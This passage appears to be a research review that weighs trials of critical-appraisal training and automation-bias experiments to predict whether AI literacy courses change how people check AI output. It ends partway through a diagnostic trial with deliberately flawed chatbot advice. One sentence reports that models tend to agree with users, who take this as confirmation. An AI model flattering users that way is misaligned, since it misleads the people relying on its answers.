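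About a quarter of the participants, 32 of 132, supplied no reports, often because they had seen no claimants during those two weeks. When Kok and colleagues gave the missing physicians in both groups a score of zero, the difference between the groups was still 6.5 points, and when they gave them all a high score, it was 6.9. A harsher check would give the missing trained physicians zero and the missing untrained ones the trained group's average, which would shrink the difference to about 3 points. That pattern is improbable, since equal numbers were missing from each group for similar reasons.

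Even if the whole effect is real, it is hard to say what caused it. The trained physicians received lectures, practice, feedback, a logbook, special search tools and library access, and the untrained ones received none of these. Most of the effect may have come from the library access or the feedback, for example. Kok and colleagues say they can't separate the contributions.

### Trials of practising doctors that found no change

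Norwegian researchers had already tried a similar combination with much less success. In *Randomised controlled trial of a theoretically grounded tailored intervention*, Forsetlund, Bradley and colleagues (2003) offered 73 of 148 municipal public health physicians a workshop, a newsletter, an email discussion list, databases, and a service that answered their questions, over a year and a half. The other 75 received a letter offering free library services. The researchers had first studied what kept such physicians from using research, and designed the programme to remove those obstacles. They also had participants sign a contract stating what they would change in their practice.

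According to the library records, no one in the comparison group used that offer. Library access alone is therefore less likely to explain the Dutch result, although a letter is a weak way to promote a library, and the Dutch physicians had more use for one.

Trained physicians rated their own knowledge of information sources and research concepts higher than the others did. Their behaviour hardly differed:

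| What the researchers examined | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Work reports using research | 0 of 17 | 1 of 25 |
| Physicians who could show advice documents using research | 3 of 52 | 0 of 58 |
| Physicians who told nursing homes about hip protectors | 2 of 73 | 0 of 75 |
| Mean score on a hypothetical planning task (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Kok and colleagues suggest that the trial found no effect because so many participants failed to return their reports. That's a good reason to ignore the first row, but not the result for hip protectors, for which the researchers had complete data. They sent every trained physician a report on whether these devices, which cushion the hips in a fall, are effective, and suggested telling the local nursing home about it. Then they telephoned all the nursing homes. Only two of the 73 physicians had made contact, and the 95% confidence interval for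 that share ends at about 10%, which is low enough to rule out a large effect.

I would not read the hip protector result as a failure of critical appraisal, though, because the physicians had nothing to appraise.

The researchers had done that for them and told them what to do next. Something else kept them from acting, perhaps lack of time or a sense that it was not their job, and teaching people to judge evidence can't remove that kind of obstacle.

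The physicians' recollections were unreliable too. They reported more database searches than the search logs showed. Trained physicians were more likely than untrained ones to say they had searched the Cochrane Library at all, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for baseline differences.

Kok and colleagues discuss two further trials with practising doctors. Shuval and colleagues (2007) trained primary care physicians and found no significant change in prescribing, test ordering or clinical examinations, though the relevant behaviours may have been too rare at the start for the trial to detect one. Schaafsma and colleagues (2007) found that trained occupational physicians gave high-quality advice more often. However, the physicians chose which cases to submit and may have sent in their best work.

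Two of these four trials found better practice. Both involved physicians who write assessments or advice about work, and the research teams overlapped. Kok and colleagues think it mattered that their physicians' coworkers and managers encouraged the use of evidence. In Norway, by contrast, Forsetlund and colleagues report that little in the job encouraged physicians to use research. Workplace encouragement is a reasonable explanation for the different results, but the trials also differed in teaching time, outcomes and country, and four trials are too few to tell which of these mattered.

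### Whether integration is the part that works

The Norwegian and Dutch programmes involved much more than a single workshop, so they can't show whether teaching on real cases is better than teaching the same content in a classroom. A few trials have compared the two approaches more directly.

*The effectiveness of a clinically integrated e-learning course in evidence-based medicine* reports a trial with 61 trainees in six obstetrics and gynaecology departments in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Some took an online course tied to their clinical work, and others attended lectures with equivalent content. The online group gained 3.5 points more in knowledge (interval −2.7 to 9.8), and attitudes changed similarly in both groups. The paper concludes that the integrated course was "at least as effective", which is slightly too strong because the interval includes results where it was a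 little worse.

A larger trial followed in Argentina, Brazil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, the Philippines, South Africa and Thailand. According to the protocol by Kulier and colleagues, trainees in the integrated group would study short online modules, apply the material to patients on ward rounds, and discuss their assignments with a senior colleague. Trainees in the comparison group would study slide presentations with similar content on their own.

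*Effectiveness of a Clinically Integrated e-Learning Course in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2012) reports that 166 of 204 trainees completed the study. The integrated group scored 43.1 out of 62 on knowledge, against 38.1 for the comparison group, and 9.1 out of 14 on skills, against 8.3. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference in skills runs from 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the true gain in skills could be trivial.

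This trial supports integrated teaching less than its title suggests. The integrated group had assignments and regular feedback from a colleague, while the other group had slides. Any well-supervised course, even one in a classroom, might beat slides. The researchers also hoped to improve hospital practice, but they measured test scores and used a questionnaire to assess how well the workplace supported evidence-based medicine. The overall questionnaire score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.25), although scores on two of its parts did.

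Kortekaas and colleagues, whose trial did examine practice, found no significant advantage for integrated teaching. Teaching people on their own cases may still be a good idea, since it adds little work when they have to handle those cases anyway. But trials have not yet shown that it determines whether a course changes practice.

### Nine lessons for children in Uganda

All of these courses taught doctors to read research. The Informed Health Choices project taught a much larger group a more basic skill: how to assess claims about treatments, such as a neighbour's claim that a herb cured a burn. Its trials are big enough that we can use them to answer questions about learning and memory that the medical trials leave open.

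In the first trial, researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools in central Uganda, chosen from a random sample, either to use the project's materials or to continue as usual. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) describes the teaching and the results a year later. Teachers attended a two-day workshop, then taught nine 80-minute lessons to children aged about 10 to 12, using a comic-style textbook. The lessons covered 12 concepts, including that personal experience is an unreliable guide to whether a treatment works and that a fair comparison requires similar groups.

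The test had two multiple-choice questions on each concept. A child who guessed every answer would get 39% right on average. The researchers set the passing score at 13 of 24 and counted 20 or more as mastery.

| Result | Taught schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, end of term | 62.4% | 43.1% |
| Mean score, one year later | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| Passed, end of term | 69.0% | 26.8% |
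| Passed, one year later | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| Mastery, end of term | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Mastery, one year later | 28.9% | 4.9% |

At the end of term, children in the schools without the lessons did barely better than guessing, so the lessons made a large difference. Most of that difference lasted over the year. The adjusted gap in mean scores narrowed from 20.0 to 16.7 percentage points, but only because the other schools caught up a little. The researchers could not explain why those schools improved by ten points, though the children may have learned something from taking the same test twice.

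Missing test results are a concern here too. A year later, 62% of the children in taught schools took the test, compared with 45% in the others. Under the researchers' most unfavourable assumption, the gap in test results would fall to 6.4 points, still in favour of the taught schools. The researchers also wrote the test to match the concepts they taught, and they note that such tests tend to produce larger effects than established ones.

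The table shows which concepts the teaching worked best for, giving the share of children who answered both questions on each concept correctly after a year.

| Concept | Taught schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Personal experience is an unreliable basis for a claim | 52.0% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting interests can make claims misleading | 47.2% | 37.0% |
| Judging a treatment requires an appropriate comparison | 32.0% | 10.3% |
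| The groups in a comparison should be similar | 29.3% | 12.1% |
| A treatment may be associated with an outcome without causing it (not taught) | 36.4% | 27.3% |

The ideas closest to critical appraisal were the hardest. Even after the lessons, about seven in ten children could not answer both questions about similar comparison groups. But taught children also did better on the last concept, which the lessons did not cover. The adjusted difference was 11.2 points, about the same as for conflicting interests, which the lessons did cover. This is some evidence of transfer to a new idea, though the idea was closely related and appeared in the same kind of test.

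The project later developed ten lessons for secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 50.5% of taught students in the Rwandan trial passed a test a year later, compared with 19.5% of the others. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that the share of taught students who passed in Kenya fell from 61.7% just after the lessons to 53.2% a year later. Retention was good in both countries, but about half of the taught students still failed a test that required only nine correct answers out of 18.

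### What the children did with claims outside the classroom

Nsangi and colleagues also asked the primary school children whether they had thought about what the last treatment claim they heard was based on. In the taught schools, 53.7% said they had, compared with 48.8% in the other schools. The adjusted difference was 4.1 percentage points (interval −1.2 to 9.6), while the difference in the share who passed the test was almost 29 points. Most of the taught children had learned how to question a claim, but they were only slightly more likely, if at all, to report having questioned the last one they heard.

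Their intentions also faded. At the end of term, taught children were 10.8 points more likely than the others to say they would find out whether a claim was based on a fair comparison. A year later the difference was 2.6 points, and its interval included zero. The taught children's test scores had risen in the meantime, so they had not simply forgotten the lessons.

Some answers did suggest better judgment. Taught children were 7.6 points more likely to give the last claim a trustworthiness rating that fitted the basis they had given for it. But under the scoring rules, doubt fitted every possible basis, including a research study, while certainty fitted only a research study. A child who had learned to doubt everything could score very well, so the measure can't show whether children became better at telling which claims to trust or just readier to reject claims. Children who reject true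 claims may go without useful care. Teachers and observers reported no adverse events during the lessons, and the project has since examined potential harms in *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*.

All of this evidence about behaviour comes from the children's own answers, not from observing which treatments they used. Children of that age also seldom choose their own treatments. Nsangi and colleagues doubt that a single set of lessons would have large long-term effects on decisions or health. They see the lessons as the start of a curriculum that returns to the same concepts over several years and adds harder ones, but this trial did not test such a curriculum.

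## What the medical evidence predicts for people who check AI

Expecting AI literacy training to work about as well as critical appraisal training is an argument by analogy. It has two premises:

1. Checking an AI output is like appraising a research paper in the respects that determine whether people use their training at work.
2. Training in critical appraisal usually raised knowledge, while its effect on practice was small or unknown.

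If both are true, training people to check AI output will probably also improve their knowledge more than their work.

The second premise summarizes the medical trials. The first is easy to make plausible. In both tasks, someone reads a confident claim, decides whether there are good grounds for it, and then decides whether it applies to the case at hand. A busy person can also skip either task. But almost any two tasks have something in common, so the argument needs similarities that affect whether skills transfer from one to the other.

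### Which likenesses matter

Psychologists have disagreed about transfer for more than a century. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the long dispute on researchers who compared very different things under the same name. Near transfer means using a skill in a situation much like the one in which the person learned it, and far transfer means using it in a very different one. Barnett and Ceci describe the distance on nine dimensions. Six of them concern the context, and a checker who leaves a typical course moves some way on each:

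| Dimension | Test at the end of the course | Checking at work |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Invented citations like those in the course | A wrong dose, a faulty formula or a missing clause |
| Physical setting | Classroom | Office or hospital ward |
| Time elapsed | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |
| Purpose | Finding errors | Finishing a job for a client or patient |
| Social setting | Other trainees and a tutor | Alone, or with colleagues who are waiting |
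| Form of the task | Short questions | A long document and its sources |

The other three dimensions concern what the person learned: how specific the skill is, what kind of improvement the researcher looks for, and how much the person has to remember without help. The demand on memory is lowest when someone tells the person which skill to use, and highest when the person has to notice that a skill is needed and recall which one.

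Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, describe a famous experiment on applying knowledge to new problems. Participants read about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road, so he attacked a fortress with small groups from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays. The same approach works if several weak rays meet at the tumour, but most participants didn't see the connection. More succeeded after reading several stories with the same solution but different details. Educators call knowledge that people have but fail to apply "inert", a term that *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* traces to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead.

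On these dimensions, the distance between training and use is much the same for a doctor who has taken a course in critical appraisal and an employee who has taken one in AI literacy. Both have to use a classroom skill months later, in the middle of other work, without a reminder. This similarity is the best reason to accept the first premise.

The medical trials can support predictions about which outcomes will improve more when people are trained to check AI, and under what conditions, but not about how much they will improve. Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because the answer depends on the combination of dimensions along which the training differs from the later task.

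### Four predictions and what would count against them

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge will rise more than behaviour | In the same people, unprompted checking improves at least as much as test scores, measured in standard deviations |
| Stand-alone lessons will do less than practice on real tasks | Lessons with the same content and length change people's work just as much |
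| Gains will depend on time, access to sources and what the workplace expects | Training helps just as much when people are rushed, lack sources or have managers who don't care about checking |
| Confidence and self-reports will track skill poorly | Self-ratings correlate with measured skill at 0.5 or more |

As with the medical trials, "no significant difference" in a small study wouldn't settle any of these.

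Research on continuing education for health professionals, a much broader field than critical appraisal, supports the prediction about knowledge and behaviour. Mansouri and Lockyer's meta-analysis of 31 studies, summarized in *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, found a medium effect on knowledge and a small one on physicians' performance. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a review of 215 studies, concludes that such meetings probably improve practice. *Improving knowledge and changing behavior towards guideline based decisions in diabetes care* reports that an earlier version of the Cochrane review found a median improvement of 6%, and less for complex behaviours. Looking for errors in fluent prose is surely a complex behaviour.

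The Dutch trial with insurance physicians measured both outcomes in the same people, so it allows a direct comparison. Dividing its effect on reports by the standard deviation of the two groups gives:

9.7 / √((19.0² + 11.2²) / 2) = 9.7 / 15.6 ≈ 0.62

The gain on the knowledge test was more than 1 standard deviation. Little and Bjork describe a similar pattern among students who learned about effective study methods. The students still knew the methods later but did not use them more.

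The gap will depend on how closely the test resembles the course. *When assessment alignment masks generalizability* (Wu, Wang and Sang, 2026) reports a pilot in which some medical students practised designing research and then took an exam that partly tested research design. They scored 5.6 points out of 100 higher than students who had attended lectures, but only 3.8 points higher when that part of the exam was excluded. These figures are unreliable, because the lecture group's scores on the three parts add up to 66.2, while the paper gives the total as 75.3. Even so, any course that ends with a test on its own examples can overstate how well its training generalizes.

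The medical evidence for practice on real tasks is weaker, since the trials of critical appraisal did not show that integration makes a course work. *The effectiveness of training strategies to improve healthcare provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) provides somewhat better support from 199 studies in 51 low- and middle-income countries. Group training improved professional health workers' practices by a median of 7.3 percentage points compared with no intervention. Training that included clinical practice or took place at the workplace did better by 6.0 to 10.4 points on average. The length of the course made little or no difference, which is evidence against blaming the results of half-day workshops on their brevity. Rowe and colleagues rate all of this evidence as low in quality. Many of the courses taught health workers what to do, such as how to treat a particular disease,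 and that is probably easier to apply than a general habit of judging claims.

Practice may help even in a classroom. In five experiments, *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer* (Needham and Begg, 1991) found that people who tried to solve or explain a training problem before hearing the answer were more likely to use that answer later without a hint than people who had memorized the same text. Trainers could likewise let trainees search an AI output for errors before pointing them out. If that provides most of the benefit of practice, stand-alone courses could do nearly as well as training on the job.

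The prediction about time, sources and expectations fits the contrast between the Dutch physicians and the Norwegian ones, who had less encouragement at work to use research. But one result from Rowe and colleagues goes against it. Adding group training to other support, such as supervision or better supplies, improved practice by a median of only 3.7 points beyond what the support achieved alone. Good conditions may partly replace training, because a supervisor who checks the work already corrects much of what a course would. The medians of 7.3 and 3.7 come from different studies, so something else may explain the difference. Still, it suggests that training could add little in a workplace with excellent support.

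In *Self-perceived competence correlates poorly with objectively measured competence in Evidence Based Medicine*, Lai and Teng (2011) compared 45 Malaysian medical students' ratings of their own abilities with their scores on an adapted Fresno test, both taken at the end of a six-month integrated programme. The correlation between self-ratings and scores was 0.13 for searching and 0.24 for appraising. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for appraising runs from about −0.06 to 0.50, so a moderate correlation is barely possible.

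The students also seemed overconfident. On average, they rated themselves at 78% of the maximum for appraising studies but scored 49% on the test. Part of that gap arises because the lowest possible rating on the questionnaire was 25% of the maximum. Counting that as zero lowers the average rating to about 71%. The students' answers also depended on the wording. About 95% were confident that they could appraise at least some types of study, yet none said they could "often" tell a good study from a not-so-good one. An employer who asks staff whether they feel able to check AI output could likewise get a yes or a no depending on how the question is worded.

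### How AI outputs differ from research papers

People who use AI get far more outputs to check than doctors get papers to read. The health professionals in south-west England looked at about one article a week to solve a problem, while someone who works with a chatbot might get 40 answers in a day. Checking each answer for five minutes would take more than three hours, and people check less when time is short. The higher volume therefore strengthens the prediction that gains depend on having time to check. It somewhat weakens the prediction that behaviour will lag behind knowledge, because people who can use a skill every day have less time to forget it. It also gives researchers many more chances to observe a change.

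An AI output responds to the user's own question rather than one chosen by researchers, which removes a useful reason for doubt. A doctor who reads about a trial in much younger patients can see that the result may not apply, but a chatbot's answer mentions the user's circumstances whether or not it takes them into account. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models tend to agree with users, who may take this as confirmation of what they already believed. Both effects make users less likely to notice a need to check, so they strengthen the prediction about knowledge and behaviour. They should also make confidence a worse guide to skill. However, users know their own situation well and may spot a mistake about it that no course taught them to look for.

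The analogy's biggest problem is that an AI output may cite no source. Critical appraisal means judging a result largely by the method that produced it, and a paper has a section describing that method. A chatbot's answer often has no such description, and it may be wrong even if it has citations and a careful structure. The checker then needs knowledge of the subject or a reliable source, and training in how AI systems fail provides neither. The prediction about access to sources is therefore stronger for AI than for medicine. Programmers are a partial exception, since they can run the code to see whether it works.

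AI errors also change. Poor randomization weakens a trial now just as it did 30 years ago, but a new model may no longer make the mistakes that a course taught people to expect, and may make others. An old experiment by the psychologist Charles Judd suggests what to teach instead. As *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* recounts, Judd had two groups aim at a target under water and explained to one of them how water bends light. At first the explanation made no significant difference, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the group that had heard it did considerably better. Teaching why models produce false statements, and how to verify a statement from any model, might likewise help only after a new model is released, and a test given on the day of the course would miss that benefit.

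AI errors change as models do, which strengthens the prediction that practice on real tasks will beat stand-alone lessons, since people who practise on their current work see the current model's mistakes. Changing errors also make self-assessment less reliable, because checkers may stay confident after their skills have gone out of date. People adjust to the errors they see, but perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten diagrams that an AI tool had supposedly drawn, with one, three or five errors among them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Taken at face value, the error rates would justify a difference of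 20 cents rather than six. But ten examples are not many, and success also depended on the participants' own instructions to the tool, so the smaller difference was partly reasonable.

In the same experiment, Anthis and colleagues decided in advance how many errors each participant would see, and a correct diagram was easy to tell from a wrong one. In the English trial, two researchers had to read and grade every critique by hand. A trainer who plants an error in an AI output can tell the trainee within seconds whether they found it, an advantage that teachers of critical appraisal never had. An employer could also plant errors in some of the outputs that staff check during ordinary work, as long as someone removes any that staff miss.

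Immediate feedback weakens the prediction about confidence more than it weakens the others. In one study that Little and Bjork describe, people who had tested themselves on a text predicted more accurately how much of it they would remember than people who had reread it, probably because the test gave them concrete evidence of what they knew. Checkers who regularly learn how many planted errors they missed should also get better at judging their own skill. Feedback during ordinary work could also narrow the gap between knowledge and behaviour, since it reminds people to check while they are doing the work that needs checking. However, the planted errors have to resemble real ones. Otherwise people may become good at finding planted errors and confident in their checking, but still miss the model's own mistakes.

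## Pilots and control-room operators trained to doubt automation

In the 1990s, aviation researchers planted errors in the output of cockpit aids and counted how often people acted on them. These experiments recorded behaviour directly, which the medical trials rarely did, but they took place in simulators, and participants knew that researchers were recording them.

The researchers counted omission and commission errors separately. Pilots make an omission error if, for example, fuel is leaking from a tank, the warning system gives no alert, and none of them looks at the fuel gauge. They make a commission error if they act on a false warning or bad advice without checking other instruments, or despite what those instruments show. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who received a false alert of an engine fire. Virtually all of them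 shut down an engine, although they had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire.

Wrong advice gives a checker something to examine, but when automation fails to report a problem, nothing prompts a check. People can therefore avoid omission errors only by watching the instruments even when nothing seems wrong.

### Students with an aid that they knew could fail

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two experiments with a simple flight simulator. Students used a joystick to keep the symbol of their aircraft lined up with a moving circle. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and displayed the response to make. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always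 accurate.

In the first experiment, 40 students had the aid and 40 did not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong directives.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

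Teaching them to ignore the aid would not have helped, though. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, students with it gave 83 right responses and students without it gave 72. This gain outweighed the errors the aid caused, so its users did better over all 100 events (88.7 against 83.7).

### What training about automation bias changed

The second experiment tested three sets of instructions on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and the other two that they must. The third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent each. After five minutes of practice, all the students flew four simulated flights in which the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

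| Instructions | Commission errors, of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Must verify, and taught about both errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Skitka reports that the third group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the others. Counting each solo student as a crew, there were 96 crews, or 32 for each set of instructions if the groups were equal. On that assumption, the published figures support only the comparison with the first group:

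taught about both errors, against "could verify": 3.84 − 2.59 = 1.25 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1)

taught about both errors, against "must verify": 3.31 − 2.59 = 0.72 (−0.2 to 1.7)

The full training thus beat the ordinary instructions by about 0.75 standard deviations, a slightly larger effect than the Dutch physicians' course had on their reports. It is less clear whether learning about the bias added anything to a plain order to verify. Minutes after learning why people obey wrong directives, the trained students still obeyed 43% of them.

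The instructions made no significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) therefore concluded that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The evidence on omission errors is weaker than that conclusion suggests. About half of the participants made none, so they had no room to improve. With a standard deviation of 1.81, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 1.3 errors, roughly two-thirds of the average. It could easily have missed a smaller but useful drop.

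Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. This result may not apply to a second checker who has time to check, because the co-pilots were also working through 75 multiplication problems. Showing half of the crews the word "Verify" next to every directive made no difference either.

Skitka gives no figures for how often each group ignored correct directives. Students would have made fewer commission errors even if they had only become less willing to obey the aid, so the experiment can't show whether they got better at telling correct directives from incorrect ones. That is plausible here, since anyone who looked at the right gauge could see whether a directive was correct.

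### Professional pilots and accountability

The students took part for course credit and had little reason to care about a missed gauge. Professionals might do better, especially if they have to answer for their decisions. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and Heers, 1998) tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays, and found that varying how far they had to account for their performance had no significant effect.

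Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. It doesn't show that employers can make people feel accountable by telling them they are responsible. The result counts somewhat against the prediction that checking depends on what the workplace expects, although a demand from an experimenter is a poor substitute for years of pressure from managers and colleagues.

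The experiment gives stronger support to the prediction that self-reports will be a poor measure of skill. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. If an inspector asked such a pilot whether other instruments had confirmed a warning, the pilot could sincerely but wrongly say yes.

In another experiment, professional experience again didn't protect pilots from following a faulty decision aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with in-flight icing. Pilots made considerably more correct decisions when the aid was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Errors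 did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing.

### Letting trainees meet a failure

Skitka's students learned about the aid's faults from verbal instructions. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether letting people experience a failure during training works better. Their participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft while doing two side tasks. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an aid raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

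In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) warned all 24 participants that a diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid also missed two of ten faults for half of the participants, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew. For the others, it handled all ten correctly. A 100-minute test followed in the same session. The aid worked properly for the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last.

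| Behaviour in the test | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on system information per minute, shortly before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Training with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors the first time participants could make them. But at the last fault, 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. For earlier diagnoses, both groups had looked at only about 60% of the information they needed to verify them.

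By the second missed fault, the group that had only received a warning had caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. But outside a laboratory, the first failure may cause an accident.

After the researchers excluded one participant for not following instructions, each group had only 11 or 12 people. The 80% and 22% fit eight people out of ten and two out of nine, so both percentages leave out at least one group member, and the paper doesn't explain why. Even so, the difference at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

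In a companion experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008), also with 24 participants, the decision aid occasionally failed during training for some participants. According to Manzey and colleagues, about five participants (21%) later followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to accept diagnoses without verifying them properly. Five errors are too few to show whether the training reduced errors as well as increasing checking.

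Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students. All of them were told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The difference is only just statistically significant (exact test, p ≈ 0.05).

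The researchers also tracked trust and checking over time among the students with longer sessions. Those who saw the aid fail early lost trust in it and regained it slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They checked 97% of the necessary information before accepting correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for students who saw no early failure, and did not take measurably longer to decide.

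More checking does not always prevent an error, though. Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had looked at everything they needed to reject it. When questioned immediately afterwards, four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway, and could not clearly say why.

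### Whether people guard only against the failure they met

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey conclude that experiencing one kind of failure protects people against that kind but not against others. In their experiment, missed alarms made people watch the system more closely when no alarm was on, but did not make them check the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier study (Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, 2006) in which participants who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. Reichenbach and colleagues' result also fits the conclusion, since an early wrong diagnosis protected students against a later one.

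Skitka's experiment doesn't fit well with the idea that people guard against whatever errors they are taught about. Her third group learned about both kinds of error and how to prevent them, yet only commission errors clearly fell. A simpler explanation is that each directive reminded the students to verify it, while nothing reminded them to look for events the aid had missed. Students already busy with a joystick would find it much harder to keep looking for missed events than to keep checking directives.

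The Berlin evidence for the explanation is also weak. With 11 or 12 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference in commission errors is about ±36 percentage points. Training with missed alarms could have cut the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis by a third or more without the experiment detecting it. The wrong diagnosis also came last, after the aid had missed two faults for both groups, so the comparison group had probably experienced failures by then too. The data on checking come from the same small groups but are more convincing because they cover the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test.

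On balance, the explanation is reasonable for failures that people have experienced but doubtful for failures they have only heard about. This matches the prediction that practice on real tasks will do more than stand-alone lessons. However, the Berlin participants who only received a warning also trained with an aid that never failed, which may have taught them to rely on it. Some of the apparent benefit of experiencing failures could therefore reflect the harm of practising with such an aid.

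If the explanation is right, trainers need to choose their examples carefully. A course in which people look for invented citations prepares them for commission errors, but it may not help them much to notice when a chatbot's summary of a drug leaves out a dangerous side effect. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs. This is harder to do for a chatbot than for an aid with two functions.

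### Preventing automation bias and reducing it

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They found it in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals.

The review's conclusion is correct if "prevent" means "eliminate". Even the most successful group in these experiments, the students who had met an early wrong diagnosis, made two errors in 44 chances. But Skitka's training reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary instructions, and the Berlin training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. Manzey co-wrote the Berlin papers, which recommend exposure to failures as a countermeasure, so the review's conclusion need not conflict with them.

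Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the bias largely to attention. They argue that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. The four students in Berlin who looked at the right readings without taking them in illustrate the problem. Fewer simultaneous tasks might help such people more than another course, but none of these training experiments varied the workload.

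Something other than exposure to failures also made a large difference. In the experiment with missed alarms, 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about 20% of the students in the 2010 experiment who had not encountered a failure. The 2010 experiment admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, and they checked over 90% of the relevant information, compared with 60% in the earlier experiment. Skill at diagnosing faults may explain part of the gap, although the two versions of the simulator also differed in other ways.

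Checking was also unusually easy in the simulators, because the instruments were accurate and a participant who doubted the aid could find out whether it was right with a glance or a few clicks. These experiments therefore mostly tested whether people would look at the instruments and pay attention to the readings within hours of their training. A physician who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis may have no similarly quick and reliable way to check it.

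## Physicians in Pakistan trained to evaluate a chatbot

Physicians can check a chatbot's diagnosis against textbooks, databases and their own medical knowledge. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, ran a trial to test how well physicians with AI literacy training diagnose cases when the chatbot is wrong. The team's paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in the journal *NEJM AI*.

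All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The workshop in south-west England, by comparison, lasted three hours. The trial's entry rules also required hands-on practice in evaluating content, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

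Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. For each case, they could consult conventional resources and a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI then offered in ChatGPT. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. They intended the errors to be subtle and clinically significant but detectable by a trained doctor. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

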